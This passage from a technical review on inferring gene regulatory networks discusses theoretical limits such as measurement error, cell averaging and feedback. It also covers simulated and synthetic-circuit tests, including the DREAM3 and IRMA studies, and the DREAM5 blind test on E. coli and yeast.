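Below a reliability of 0.64, the false edge scores higher than either true edge. ARACNE deletes a true edge below the same threshold, because A and C share more information with each other than either shares with the measured B. Collecting more samples only makes the analyst more confident in the mistake, and about 60 are enough to make a partial correlation of 0.26 statistically significant.

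Blum and colleagues simulated a cascade, and both partial correlation and conditional mutual information produced this false edge. Their method avoids the bias by using knowledge of which genes the experimenter perturbed, but it requires the noise to be equally large for every gene, or its relative size to be known.

### Averaging over many cells

Regulation takes place inside single cells, but a bulk sample measures total expression across thousands or millions of them. Chu, Glymour and colleagues (2003), in *A statistical problem for inference to regulatory structure*, showed that the expression levels of genes A and C can be independent given that of gene B in every cell, while their totals across cells are still dependent given the total for B.

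In one example, A is equally likely to have any whole-number level from 0 to 4, and B is the square of A. C equals B if a switch in the cell is on, which has probability p, and is zero otherwise. If B adds up to 16 in a sample of four cells, either A is 4 in one cell and 0 in the others, or A is 2 in all four. For C to add up to 16 as well, the switch must be on in the cell where A is 4 in the first case, which has probability p, and in all four cells in the second, which has probability p⁴. If p is 0.5, these probabilities are 50% and about 6%. The total of A, which is 4 in the first case and 8 in the second, therefore helps to predict the total of C even when the analyst knows the total of B.

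The problem does not arise if all effects are linear and the noise is normal, or if genes are simply on or off and form a single chain or fan-out. Chu and colleagues doubted that these exceptions matter in biology. The regulation of *Endo16*, a well-studied sea urchin gene, involves switches and products much like those in their example. They concluded that researchers had little reason to trust networks inferred from associations in bulk data. Wimberly, Danks and colleagues later reported in *Problems for Structure Learning* that a simulation with realistic data confirmed that the problem is important.

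I think this conclusion is somewhat too strong. When the average response of C is proportional to B, as in the four-cell example, the effect fades in samples of thousands of cells because the totals approach a normal distribution, but it persists when the average response is curved. If B is the square of A and C is the square root of B, apart from a little noise, the total of C follows the total of A almost exactly and the total of B less closely, however many cells there are. The argument also applies only to cells that vary independently. When a new growth medium shifts all the cells in a sample together, each total is a multiple of the level in a typical cell, and the problem disappears. Bulk collections contain both kinds of variation, so the size of the error is hard to predict.

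### Feedback loops and snapshots

The definition of Markov equivalence above covers only networks without cycles. If A and B regulate each other, their correlation is a single number that depends on two unknown effects, so many combinations of those effects will fit it.

*One Intervention per Component is Enough* (Salehkaleybar, 2026) shows that interventions also help in a linear model with random noise, observed only at steady state. With n genes, the model has n² + 2n unknowns: the effects and decay rates, the outside inputs and the noise levels. Two genes have eight unknowns, but their means, variances and covariance give only five equations. An intervention that cuts one gene off from its regulators gives five more. Salehkaleybar proves that one such intervention is enough to determine the unknowns, up to a common scale, for any group of genes that all affect one another through loops.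 The scale remains unknown because the steady-state data are the same however fast the whole system runs.

In a larger network, one intervention per group is enough if a single group lies upstream of all the others. The proof also relies on some technical conditions, which Salehkaleybar checked numerically but did not prove in general.

Even in a network without loops, a snapshot can suggest a direct link that doesn't exist. Wang and Wang note that in a cascade where A regulates B and B regulates C, the histories of A and C are independent given the history of B, but their levels at one moment may still be dependent given the level of B. If each gene drifts towards the current level of its regulator at the same rate, and the random disturbances to B and C have a tenth of the variance of those to A, the partial correlation of A and C given B in a snapshot is −0.29, even with no hidden variables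 and no measurement error.

Single-cell sequencing destroys the cell, so it can only give snapshots. Many programs try to reconstruct how cells develop from the range of states in one sample. In *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018) start from an equation that balances the number of cells in each state:

∂c/∂t = −∇·(c v) + R c

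Here c is the density of cells in a given state of expression, v is their average velocity through the space of states, and R is the net rate at which cells appear there through division or migration, or disappear. A snapshot shows only c, which leaves a good deal open:

- If the analyst does not know where cells enter and leave, the same range of states could be a development in either direction.
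- A net flow could be a steady stream or the difference between two opposing streams.
- Cells that go round in a regular cycle can have the same density as cells that fluctuate at random.
- Two cells with the same mRNA may have different futures because of something unmeasured, such as how their DNA is packaged.

Weinreb and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming that a cell's mRNA fixes the probabilities of its future states, that random noise is the same everywhere, that there are no oscillations, and that the rates at which cells enter and exit are known. These assumptions may be reasonable for predicting what a blood stem cell will become, but they are less suitable for inferring a network, because oscillations in gene expression are a sign of feedback. Even if the dynamics were completely known, more than one mechanism could explain them.

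RNA velocity adds some information about time. It estimates how fast each gene's expression is changing by comparing newly copied mRNA with mRNA that the cell has already processed. But Meng and Wang (2026), in *Decoding gene regulatory networks from single-cell RNA velocity*, prove that the network can still be undetermined. If B is always twice as high as A in unperturbed cells, a target whose production rate is 2A behaves like one whose rate is B, or A + B/2. No estimator can distinguish these possibilities without data from a perturbation that changes the ratio of A to B.

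Meng and Wang show that the network in their linear model is identifiable if and only if the regulators, pooled across all conditions, vary in every possible direction. The result assumes that the cells' trajectories and mRNA processing rates are known, although in practice analysts have to estimate both. A perturbation dataset from human RPE1 cells met the condition, but the inferred network did not consistently improve predictions on held-out data.

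### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, examine how many interventions are needed to work out a whole network. In each experiment, the experimenter can randomise a variable by setting its level by chance, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Randomising only one gene of a pair shows whether it affects the other. Randomising neither shows whether they are linked at all, and randomising both shows nothing about the pair. Every pair therefore needs one experiment that randomises just one of its genes, and another that randomises either neither gene or only the other one.

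If each experiment randomises one gene, a network of N genes requires N − 1 experiments in the worst case. If each can randomise any number of genes at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, rounding the logarithm down. For eight genes, the experimenter could randomise genes 1–4, then 1, 2, 5 and 6, then 1, 3, 5 and 7. For every pair of genes, at least one of these experiments randomises one gene and not the other. But gene 1 is randomised in all three, which would hide anything that regulates it, so a fourth experiment without any intervention is necessary.

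For the 4,297 genes in the *E. coli* data, this means 4,296 experiments on single genes or 13 on many genes at once. Each of the 13 would require randomising about half the genome, which no laboratory can do. Limiting the number of genes per experiment increases the number of experiments needed. If an experimenter can randomise at most 16 of 1,024 genes at once, the worst case is 191 experiments.

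These figures assume no hidden common causes, no feedback and no sampling error. Eberhardt and colleagues also note that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising it. Danks, Glymour and Spirtes, in *The Computational and Experimental Complexity of Gene Perturbations for Regulatory Network Search*, drop some of these assumptions and get a far more pessimistic result. Their experimenter can only leave a gene alone, knock it out or overexpress it, and compares average expression between experiments without using correlations. The network may contain feedback, as well as regulators that act only when other genes are in a particular state. To rule out an edge, the experimenter must therefore try every combination of states for the other genes. For nine genes, the worst case is 472,392 experiments.

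Danks and colleagues applied this analysis to a published series of ten experiments on nine yeast genes, and found that at least 10¹⁸ of the about 5 × 10²¹ possible networks were consistent with the results. They concluded that perturbations are useful for confirming a network found in other ways but impractical for finding one. Modern screens fall somewhere between the two analyses. They suppress genes rather than randomise them, but they measure many cells for each knockdown, so analysts can also use the correlations within each condition.

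### How much of a real network is within reach

Most experiments perturb only some of the genes. Blum and colleagues asked what share of the links an analyst could then infer, assuming linear effects, no noise, no variation except from the perturbations and as many experiments as necessary. An analyst cannot infer a link if the regulator's activity can be calculated exactly from the rest of the network. For example, if the experimenter perturbs only A, and A regulates both B and C, then B's activity tracks A's exactly, and the data cannot show whether A or B regulates C.

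Links from regulators with many targets are the hardest to infer, because several of those targets are likely to be unperturbed. Gene regulatory networks have many such hubs. According to Blum and colleagues, concentrating the perturbations on hubs makes inference worse, even though transcription factors are the obvious genes to knock out. They applied their method to yeast data with 1,441 single-gene knockouts, about 23% of the genes measured, and estimated from simulations that they had found less than 10% of the direct interactions. The theoretical limit could be higher in practice if natural variation in the unperturbed genes adds information.

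Veber, Guziolowski and colleagues (2008), in *Inferring the role of transcription factors in regulatory networks*, took on a task that seems easier. They took the edges of an *E. coli* network as given (1,529 genes and 3,802 edges) and tried to infer only whether each edge represents activation or repression. They proved that their approach can determine this for at most 1,551 edges, or 40.8%.

One approach uses only the direction in which each gene changes between two steady states. It assumes that if a gene changes, the change in at least one of its regulators must explain it. Suppose B and C regulate A, and all three rise. B and C could both be activators, or one could be an activator and the other a repressor. A second experiment in which B rises, C falls and A rises would, combined with the first, show that B is an activator. But if a shared regulator always moves B and C in the same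 direction, that second experiment never occurs, and the roles remain undetermined.

The 40.8% figure is for an analyst who observes every gene without error in every conceivable experiment, of which there are more than 2⁵⁰. About 30 random experiments were enough to determine a third of the roles, and experiments beyond the first 100 added little. The limit is specific to this rule, and a method that used the sizes of the changes could determine some of the remaining roles. The result shows that an analyst can know which genes are linked and still be unable to determine most of their roles.

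Only 28 of the 1,529 genes were on a feedback loop or upstream of one. Each of the other 1,501 genes is its own group in Salehkaleybar's sense, so intervening once per group would require more than 1,500 interventions.

### What extra assumptions buy

Researchers have several replies to these limits, each of which adds information that the expression table does not contain.

One is sparsity, the assumption that each gene has few regulators. It makes inference possible with fewer samples than genes, and it excludes most of the 10¹⁸ yeast networks because they have many unnecessary edges. Blum and colleagues found that a sparse version of their method could exceed their theoretical limit, which does not assume sparsity. But sparsity does not help with Markov equivalence in the cascade, since all three equivalent networks have two edges. It also does not settle whether a target follows A or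 B when B is always twice A, because either answer needs only one edge. The analyst also has to decide how sparse the network should be, and Blum and colleagues see no obvious way to do that without verified interactions.

Noise that is not normally distributed can reveal which gene affects the other. Suppose A is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and B equals A plus independent noise spread evenly over the same range. If the analyst predicts B from A, the errors have the same spread at every level of A. If the analyst predicts A from B, the spread depends on B, because A must be near 1 when B is near 2 but can be anywhere from −1 to 1 when B is 0. The errors are independent of the predictor only in the true direction. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that this asymmetry identifies the whole network if effects are linear, there are no cycles or hidden causes, and at most one gene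 has normally distributed noise.

This reply depends on features of the data beyond means and correlations. Raharinirina, Peppert and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring gene regulatory networks from single-cell RNA-seq temporal snapshot data*, argue that inference from single-cell snapshots requires such features. Bulk data preserve them poorly, because summing expression over thousands of independently varying cells makes almost any distribution nearly normal. In single-cell data, instrument noise is also non-normal, and an analyst could mistake its shape for evidence of direction.

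Time series can in principle reveal more of the network. Wang and Wang show that the data would determine all of it, including its loops, if an experimenter could measure the same cells repeatedly, because causes can only act forwards in time. This requires the table to include all the relevant genes and the interval between measurements to be short. If the measurements miss every other step of the cascade, A at one time predicts C at the next, and the false edge from A to C reappears.

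Since sequencing kills the cell, real time series consist of different cells at each time point. Wang and Wang find that such data from unperturbed cells determine only part of the network, as a single snapshot does. Lavenant (2021), in *Towards a mathematical theory of trajectory inference*, proves that snapshots at several times are enough to recover the cells' trajectories for a certain class of random processes, though recovering trajectories is not the same as recovering the network. *WENDY* (2024) infers the network from the covariances between genes at two time points, but it also relies on a perturbation, because its data come from cells that an intervention has pushed out of their steady state. *Inferring gene regulation dynamics from static snapshots of gene expression variability* describes how to get information about time from a single snapshot by attaching two fluorescent reporters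 that mature at different speeds, so that each reflects the cell's activity over a different period.

Prior knowledge is the easiest of these additions to obtain. If B is the only transcription factor in the example, it must regulate both A and C. If A and B are both transcription factors and C is not, the cascade and the fan-out both remain possible. A list of transcription factors doesn't show which of two linked transcription factors regulates the other, and restricting candidates to the list excludes every other kind of regulator. When Blum and colleagues let any gene be a regulator in yeast, the strongest candidates included signalling proteins and proteins that repackage DNA, as well as transcription factors.

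## Tests on simulated networks and on circuits built in cells

Theory sets an upper limit on what expression data can reveal, but a program may fall well short of it. Measuring the shortfall requires running the program on data from a network whose edges are already known. Marbach and colleagues explain in their 2010 study why such networks are hard to find. Competitors in a blind test would recognise a well-studied network and could look up the answers, and no experiment can establish all the true edges in a little-studied one. Most researchers therefore simulated networks on a computer, and a few built small ones inside living cells.

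### The DREAM project

Gustavo Stolovitzky of IBM, Andrea Califano and others set up DREAM, the Dialogue on Reverse Engineering Assessment and Methods, so that researchers would no longer have to rely on comparisons run by the methods' inventors. They took the format from CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DREAM is double-blind. The teams do not know the true network, and the organisers score the teams' ranked lists without knowing which methods produced them. Teams stay anonymous unless they win or choose to give their names.

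After the second round, DREAM2, some participants objected that a contest should ask only for things that can be measured, since a gene network is itself a model of the cell. Prill, Marbach and colleagues (2010) report in *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* that the organisers saw some merit in this. Two of the four DREAM3 challenges, which ran in the summer of 2008, asked for withheld measurements instead of network edges. In one of them, both winning teams filled in missing protein levels from statistical patterns without modelling the signalling network. The fourth challenge tested network inference directly.

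### How GeneNetWeaver makes a network

For that challenge, the organisers used GeneNetWeaver, a program that cuts modules out of known biological networks so that the simulated genes are connected realistically. They made two networks from *E. coli* and three from yeast at each of three sizes: 10, 50 and 100 genes. The 100-gene networks had between 119 and 551 edges.

The program then gives each gene two equations, one for its mRNA level x and one for its protein level y:

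dx/dt = m · f(y) − λ_RNA · x

dy/dt = r · x − λ_prot · y

Here m is the gene's maximum rate of transcription, r is the rate at which the cell makes protein from the mRNA, and the two λs are the rates at which mRNA and protein break down. The function f depends on the protein levels of the gene's regulators and ranges from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). Some regulators act independently in f, and others act only in combination. The program simulates a knockout by setting m to zero and a knockdown by halving m.

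The teams received the normal level of every gene, and the levels measured after each gene in turn was knocked out and after it was knocked down. They also received 4, 23 or 46 time series of 21 points each, depending on the size of the network. The organisers added moderate, normally distributed noise and withheld the protein levels. This was more and better data than laboratories usually have.

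### How the teams did

Twenty-nine teams entered the 10-gene contest, 27 the 50-gene contest and 22 the 100-gene contest. Each team had to predict all five networks of a given size, for a total of 390 predictions. The organisers compared each prediction with 100,000 random ones to estimate the probability that guessing would match its AUPR, and did the same for its AUROC. A team's score is the negative logarithm of these probabilities, averaged over both measures and all five networks, so a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 1 in 100.

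On average, 11 of the 29 methods were not significantly better than guessing, and most had a precision below 0.5. Using AUROC alone and treating each network size separately, Prill and colleagues counted 26 failures out of 29 for 10 genes, 14 out of 27 for 50 genes and 8 out of 22 for 100 genes. The 10-gene result probably makes the methods look worse than they were, because a network that small has so few edges that even a fairly good list of predicted edges can be hard to tell from a lucky one. Some teams may also have been beginners, although Marbach and colleagues note that well-known practitioners appeared at every rank.

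The type of method made little difference. Correlation, mutual information, Bayesian networks and dynamical models all appeared both among the top five teams and among the teams that did no better than chance.

A very significant score did not imply an accurate network. The group that developed the Inferelator came second on the 100-gene networks with a score of 45, which means that guessing would do as well about once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. But its AUPR was only around 0.2, according to figures that *ENNET*, a paper on a later inference method, gives for the best teams:

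| 100-gene network | True edges | AUPR by chance | AUPR, winner | AUPR, second | AUROC, winner | AUROC, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* 1 | 125 | 0.013 | 0.694 | 0.209 | 0.948 | 0.854 |
| *E. coli* 2 | 119 | 0.012 | 0.806 | 0.249 | 0.960 | 0.845 |
| Yeast 1 | 166 | 0.017 | 0.493 | 0.184 | 0.915 | 0.783 |
| Yeast 2 | 389 | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.192 | 0.856 | 0.750 |
| Yeast 3 | 551 | 0.056 | 0.433 | 0.161 | 0.783 | 0.667 |

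### Why a simple method won

The winners, a team from Yale, came first at all three sizes. Their method, described in *Improved Reconstruction of In Silico Gene Regulatory Networks* (Yip, Alexander and colleagues, 2010), starts by identifying changes in the knockout data that are too large to be noise. This requires an estimate of the noise, which requires knowing which genes a knockout doesn't affect. The team therefore made a rough estimate of the noise, set aside every pair of genes with a suspiciously large change, estimated the noise and the normal levels again from the remaining pairs, and repeated this several times. They then put every pair with a probability above 99% of being a real response at the top of the list. The method does not try to separate direct from indirect effects.

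This first batch contained 2,636 predictions across the five 100-gene networks and correctly identified 886 of their 1,350 true edges. The next four batches, which came from differential equations that the team fitted to the time series, added 9,028 predictions, of which only 159 were true. The equations also took nearly all of the 78 hours of computing time that the 100-gene networks required on a high-end cluster.

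Prill and colleagues later tried an even simpler method, a knockout z-score much like the one Greenfield and colleagues used. It would have come second on the 10-gene networks, first on the 50-gene networks and joint first on the 100-gene networks. In these data, knocking out a gene changed its direct targets much more than its indirect targets, so the largest changes usually corresponded to true edges. Prill and colleagues suspect this was because none of the 15 networks contained a feedback loop, and they do not conclude that the z-score is the best method in general.

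The organisers also found that the usual way of checking a network, testing its top few predictions in the laboratory, can mislead. On one 100-gene network, the winner's first few edges were false, but its precision then rose to about 0.7 and stayed there far down the list. The runner-up's first few edges were all true, but its precision then fell sharply. A laboratory that tested the top ten edges from each list would have preferred the runner-up, which was the better choice only if the laboratory wanted no more than those ten edges.

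### Three systematic errors

To find out where the methods went wrong, Marbach and colleagues looked at three-gene patterns in the 50- and 100-gene networks. They converted each edge's rank in a list into a confidence, from 100% for the first edge to 0% for the last. They then tested whether the edges in each pattern had a higher or lower median confidence than all the true edges in the network. The fan-out, cascade and fan-in errors recurred, and every method made them to some degree.

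Knockouts offer some protection against fan-out errors, since deleting one of two genes that share a regulator leaves the other unchanged. They do not protect against cascade errors, which are false shortcuts, and the winning method made these errors more often than other methods did. In one 10-gene network, G1 represses G4 and G4 represses G9, so deleting G1 lowers G9. Nine of the first ten edges that Yip and colleagues predicted for this network were true, but the other was a false edge from G1 to G9. The only true edge missing from the ten was the one from G4 to G9.

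Knockouts can also miss true edges into a gene with several regulators, which is the fan-in error. Suppose either of two activators is enough to turn a gene on, and each is bound to the gene's DNA 90% of the time, independently of the other. The gene is then on 99% of the time. Deleting one activator reduces this to 90%, a change that moderate noise can hide. If the gene had only one activator, deleting that activator would turn the gene off.

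For most teams, this last error did the most damage. The method in fourth place on the 100-gene networks gave a median confidence of 97% to edges that were their target's only input, but 46% to edges into genes with nine regulators, which is no better than guessing. Only the winner still did well on such genes. The fan-in error also explains why many methods had trouble with feed-forward loops, since two of the three edges in a loop lead to the same gene. It may also be partly why all the teams in the table did worse on the denser yeast networks. The last yeast network has more than five regulators per gene on average, compared with just over one in the first *E. coli* network.

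Prill and colleagues pooled the teams' predictions to check for the two kinds of false edge. In one 100-gene network, they examined the 1% of absent edges that the most teams wrongly predicted. About 52% of these were shortcuts or links between genes with a shared regulator, compared with under 10% of the other absent edges.

Since the methods made these errors in different proportions, the organisers tried averaging the teams' rankings. On the 10-gene networks, a combination of the top five teams beat the winner, and a combination of all 29 would have come second. On the 100-gene networks, no combination beat the winner, but adding the poor rankings did surprisingly little harm. Averaging cannot recover an edge that every team misses. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* examined the submissions to a 100-gene DREAM challenge and found 32 to 78 true edges in each network that every submission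 missed. Between 56% and 86% of these were impossible for any method to infer from the data supplied.

### What changes when the simulator changes

Teams that scored high in DREAM2 did not score high in DREAM3. Prill and colleagues give several possible reasons. Some of the DREAM2 networks had feedback loops, different people had generated the data with somewhat different equations, and those data had no added noise. Some teams may also have changed their methods.

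DREAM4, the 2009 round, added a contest with no knockouts. The organisers slightly perturbed all 100 genes at once, recorded the resulting steady state, and repeated this with different perturbations. Huynh-Thu and colleagues, who designed GENIE3 for this kind of data, compare the resulting profiles to expression profiles from different patients. Such data are cheaper and more common than knockout data but contain less information. DREAM4 also changed the noise, which had been normally distributed in DREAM3. The Yale team's method assumed normally distributed noise, and according to *ENNET* it fell to seventh place.

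The fan-in problem remained in DREAM4. *Ensemble Inference and Inferability of Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated a complete set of knockouts for its 100-gene networks, with five replicates, and recorded which genes responded to each knockout. Of the expected responses that did not appear, 90% involved genes with several regulators, because the remaining regulators made up for the missing one.

Muldoon, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Network inference performance complexity*, simulated small networks with systematically varied combinations of wiring pattern, logic gate (whether a gene needs both of its regulators or either one), reaction rates, noise and choice of stimulated gene. To compare algorithms that score edges on different scales, they measured each score against the scores that the same algorithm gave on null data. Even with the same wiring and gate, accuracy depended heavily on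 the reaction rates, which an analyst normally does not know. Oddly, when two genes fed into a gate and the experimenter stimulated one of them, the algorithms assigned higher confidence to the edge from the other. Muldoon and colleagues conclude that a good algorithm can give misleading results even on high-quality data.

Simulation is good at exposing errors of logic. If a method mistakes an indirect effect for a direct one when every gene has been knocked out and the noise is moderate, it will very likely make the same mistake in a real cell. Marbach and colleagues expect all three errors to be worse in real cells. They also expect methods that do badly in simulation to do even worse on real networks, but this is less certain. The DREAM3 organisers ran a well-known algorithm, which they did not name, on their simulated data, and it did no better than chance. The algorithm needed linked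 genes to vary together across many conditions. This signal was almost absent from the simulated data, but some real datasets do contain it.

High scores are even harder to carry over to real cells, because they depend on whether those cells meet the simulator's assumptions, and no simulation can test that. GeneNetWeaver leaves out the packaging of DNA and everything that regulates a gene after transcription, and its noise is simpler than a real instrument's. Joel Bader, in a published review of *Structural influence of gene networks on their inference*, objected to tests on simulated 100-gene networks for similar reasons. He thought the results were probably too optimistic and that the ranking of the methods might change on real data. TIGRESS's AUPR was much lower on *E. coli* than on a simulated network, which is some evidence that simulated results are too optimistic.

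### A five-gene circuit in yeast

Another way to know a network's true edges is to build the network. Cantone, Marucci and colleagues (2009), in *A Yeast Synthetic Network for In Vivo Assessment*, built a five-gene circuit called IRMA in yeast cells. They attached genes that encode well-known regulators to promoters (the stretches of DNA that control when a gene is on) from different genes. For example, they attached the gene *GAL4* to a promoter that responds to the protein Cbf1, so that Cbf1 regulated *GAL4*. They also deleted or modified the cell's own copies of the five genes to minimize interference from the rest of the genome.

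In the main loop, *SWI5* activates *CBF1*, *CBF1* activates *GAL4*, and *GAL4* activates *SWI5*. *SWI5* also activates *GAL80* and *ASH1*, and *ASH1* represses *CBF1*. These are six of the circuit's eight edges. The other two are between the proteins Gal4 and Gal80, which bind to each other. In glucose, Gal80 keeps Gal4 inactive and the circuit is off. Galactose releases Gal4 and switches the circuit on.

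Cantone and colleagues measured the five mRNAs at 16 time points after switching the circuit on and at 21 after switching it off. They also overexpressed each gene in turn, in both sugars, and measured the steady state. *Reconstructing nonlinear dynamic models of gene regulation using stochastic sampling* reports that DREAM2 used an early set of data from the circuit as a blind challenge.

They then tried the published programs TSNI, NIR, BANJO and ARACNE. TSNI uses differential equations for time series, NIR uses them for steady states, and BANJO uses Bayesian networks. The last column of the table gives the probability, calculated here from their figures, of finding at least as many true edges by picking the same number of edges at random from the 20 possible ones.

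| Data | Program | Edges predicted | True edges found (of 8) | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on | TSNI | 5 | 4 | 6% |
| Switching off | TSNI | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| Switching off | BANJO | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| Overexpression, galactose | NIR | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| Overexpression, galactose | BANJO | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| Overexpression, glucose | NIR | 5 | 2 | 69% |
| Overexpression, glucose | BANJO | 6 | 3 | 46% |

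BANJO did no better than chance on the switching-on data, and neither did ARACNE on the steady-state data. ARACNE does not infer the direction of links, and seven of the ten possible undirected links in IRMA are real, so randomly chosen links would have a precision of 0.7 on average.

Cantone and colleagues treat any precision above the 0.4 expected from guessing as significant, but the last column suggests this is too generous. Even the best result, four true edges out of five, would happen by chance about once in 17 attempts, and it was the best of several. The agreement between programs is somewhat better evidence. TSNI and NIR used data from different experiments and found the same three edges from *SWI5*.

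Most of the false edges involved *GAL4* and *GAL80*. Since mRNA data do not show the link between their proteins, the team also scored the results with the two genes merged into one. TSNI then recovered four of the six edges in the simplified network from the switching-on data, with no false edges. The correction is reasonable, although the team made it after seeing where the errors were.

The experiments also revealed complications that GeneNetWeaver does not include. Moving the cells between sugars involved washing them, and the washing alone temporarily raised *GAL4* and *GAL80* mRNA, even when the cells went from glucose back into glucose. A program could easily mistake this for regulation. When the team overexpressed *CBF1*, *SWI5* rose significantly, but *GAL4*, which lies between them in the network, responded only weakly. The Gal4 protein is stable, so a small or brief rise in its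 mRNA is enough to activate *SWI5*. From mRNA data alone, *CBF1* would seem to regulate *SWI5* directly.

Cantone and colleagues expect a program that does well on IRMA to do well on larger networks too, with exceptions such as ARACNE, provided the amount of data grows with the number of genes. Their data include one overexpression experiment per gene in each of two sugars. For the 4,297 genes in the *E. coli* table, the same coverage would take about 8,600 experiments.

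## DREAM5: the blind test on bacteria and yeast

DREAM5, the 2010 round of the DREAM contests, tested inference methods on whole organisms. Researchers know the edges of a simulated network or synthetic circuit because they designed it, but nobody knows all the edges in a natural cell. The gold standard was therefore the edges that biologists had already established. This makes the scores less certain than those from simulation, but they come from the kind of data people want to use.

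### How the contest worked

The organisers collected published microarrays for *E. coli*, the yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* and *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes many human infections. They also used GeneNetWeaver to simulate a fourth dataset from a network with the structure of the *E. coli* network plus 10% random edges. The figures below come from Marbach and colleagues, who published the results in 2012, except for the edge counts, which come from Haury and colleagues.

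| Dataset | Genes | Likely transcription factors | Arrays | Conditions | Gold-standard edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,643 | 195 | 805 | 487 | 4,012 |
| *E. coli* | 4,297 | 296 | 805 | 487 | 2,066 |
| Yeast | 5,667 | 183 | 536 | 321 | 3,940 |
| *S. aureus* | 2,677 | 90 | 160 | 53 | none |

To stop teams from looking up the answers, the organisers replaced the gene names with codes and did not name the organisms. Haury and colleagues, who entered the contest, learned which dataset was simulated only after the deadline. The teams did receive a list of likely transcription factors and a description of each array, including any gene the experimenter had deleted. Twenty-nine teams submitted ranked lists of up to 100,000 edges per dataset. The organisers also ran six widely used programs, including CLR and ARACNE, which brought the total to 35 methods.

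The two biological gold standards rest on different kinds of evidence. For *E. coli*, the organisers used the edges that the RegulonDB database rates as strongly supported. For yeast, they required both experimental evidence that the transcription factor binds DNA near the gene and a conserved binding sequence that matches the factor. The yeast criteria are good evidence of binding, but a protein can bind near a gene without changing its expression.

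Only transcription factors could be regulators, so the list of them fixed the direction of every edge to an ordinary gene, and the contest tested direction only between pairs of transcription factors. *Bayesian Copula Directional Dependence is Cross-Network Robust for Gene-Regulatory Pair Direction* (2026) reuses the DREAM5 networks for a more direct test, in which a method is given known edges in both the correct and reversed directions and has to distinguish them.

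### Scores compared with chance

For the simulated network, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, count 4,012 true and 274,380 false pairs, so random guessing has an AUPR of 0.014. The chance level is also about 0.014 for *E. coli*, and about 0.017 for yeast. Haury and colleagues list the AUPRs of the three teams with the best overall results:

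| Method | Simulated | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 (random forests) | 0.291 | 0.093 | 0.021 |
| ANOVA-based method | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.022 |
| TIGRESS (sparse regression) | 0.301 | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Random guessing | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

These methods did 17 to 21 times as well as chance on the simulated network and five to nine times as well as chance in *E. coli*. In yeast they were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.517 to 0.519. Two other entries, both combinations of several methods, had the highest AUPRs in yeast.

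The organisers ranked the teams by an overall score like the one in DREAM3, based on the probability that a random list would match a team's AUPR or AUROC. They drew the random lists from edges that the teams had submitted, so the comparison was harder than one with pure guesses. GENIE3 scored 104.7 on the simulated network, 14.8 in *E. coli* and 1.4 in yeast. The ANOVA-based method, which measures how much of a target's variation goes with that of a transcription factor, scored 54.0, 45.9 and 2.2. GENIE3 won the contest with an average of 40.3 to the ANOVA-based method's 34.0, but only because of the simulated network. On the two real organisms, the ANOVA-based method averaged 24.0 and GENIE3 averaged 8.1.

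Rankings can also depend on the software that computes the AUPR. Chen and colleagues rescored the 29 teams' lists for the simulated network with ten popular tools, and one team ranked second with one tool and 25th with another. Much of the discrepancy arises when many edges have the same confidence score. If a method puts one true edge first and ties all the others, its AUPR should be about 0.014, since everything after the first edge is a guess. Some programs instead draw a straight line from a precision of 1 at the start of the curve to 0.014 at the end, which gives an AUPR of about 0.51. The tools that avoid such straight lines mostly gave consistent results on the DREAM5 lists.

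Later methods have improved more on the simulated network than on the real ones. *Fast and accurate inference of gene regulatory networks through robust precision matrix* introduced PORTIA in 2022 and compared it with five older methods and a PORTIA variant. ENNET had the highest AUPR on the simulated network, 0.438, but only 0.054 in *E. coli*, below GENIE3 and TIGRESS. PORTIA did best in both organisms, with 0.110 in *E. coli* and 0.028 in yeast. Its *E. coli* figure is still slightly below the ANOVA-based method's 2010 result. *Gene regulatory network inference using mixed-norms regularized multivariate model with covariance selection* later reported overall results for its own models that were close to PORTIA's.

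### What separated good methods from bad ones

No family of methods was best. Regression methods, for example, ranged from third place overall to fourth from last. Several of them used the same Lasso penalty and differed mainly in how they resampled the data. All the best regression methods resampled, and the worst ones did not. How a method was implemented therefore mattered more than the statistical idea behind it. Bayesian networks did worse than average. Marbach and colleagues attribute this to the slow search for a good network, which leaves little time for resampling.

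The families did differ in which edges they found. Marbach and colleagues compared the ranked lists and found that methods from the same family tended to predict similar edges, even when one was much more accurate than another. Mutual information and correlation did better on feed-forward loops, fan-ins and fan-outs, while regression and Bayesian networks did better on cascades. We would expect this trade-off from the three-gene examples.

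Methods that explicitly used knockout and overexpression arrays were better at finding the targets of the altered transcription factors and at determining which of two transcription factors regulates the other, but they also predicted more false shortcuts in cascades. The effect was clearest in *E. coli*, which had 67 such arrays, compared with three for yeast and none for *S. aureus*. Arrays with other treatments, such as drugs or new growth conditions, were also informative, but less so.

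The results for the ANOVA-based method fit this pattern, because it gave extra weight to arrays from experiments that altered a transcription factor. According to *NIMEFI*, a paper on combining inference methods, this use of the array descriptions put it ahead in *E. coli*. GENIE3 and TIGRESS did not use the descriptions.

The PORTIA comparison measured the value of the knockout arrays by removing them. PORTIA's overall score on DREAM5 fell from 75.4 to 41.7, although the knockouts covered only 1.1% of the genes on average. GENIE3's score fell from 39.3 to zero, while that of TIGRESS rose slightly, from 31.8 to 33.9. GENIE3 does not treat knockouts specially, so it is surprising that losing a few arrays removed all of its advantage over chance. The PORTIA result is easier to interpret, since PORTIA computes a separate score from the knockouts.

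### Why yeast was harder

Marbach and colleagues tested the assumption that a transcription factor's mRNA level correlates with those of its targets, and found that it holds in *E. coli* but not in yeast. They attribute the difference to yeast being a eukaryote, an organism whose cells have a nucleus, because eukaryotes regulate genes in more complex ways, often after the mRNA is made. They suggest that accurate inference in eukaryotes will also need other data, such as where proteins bind and how the cell packages its DNA.

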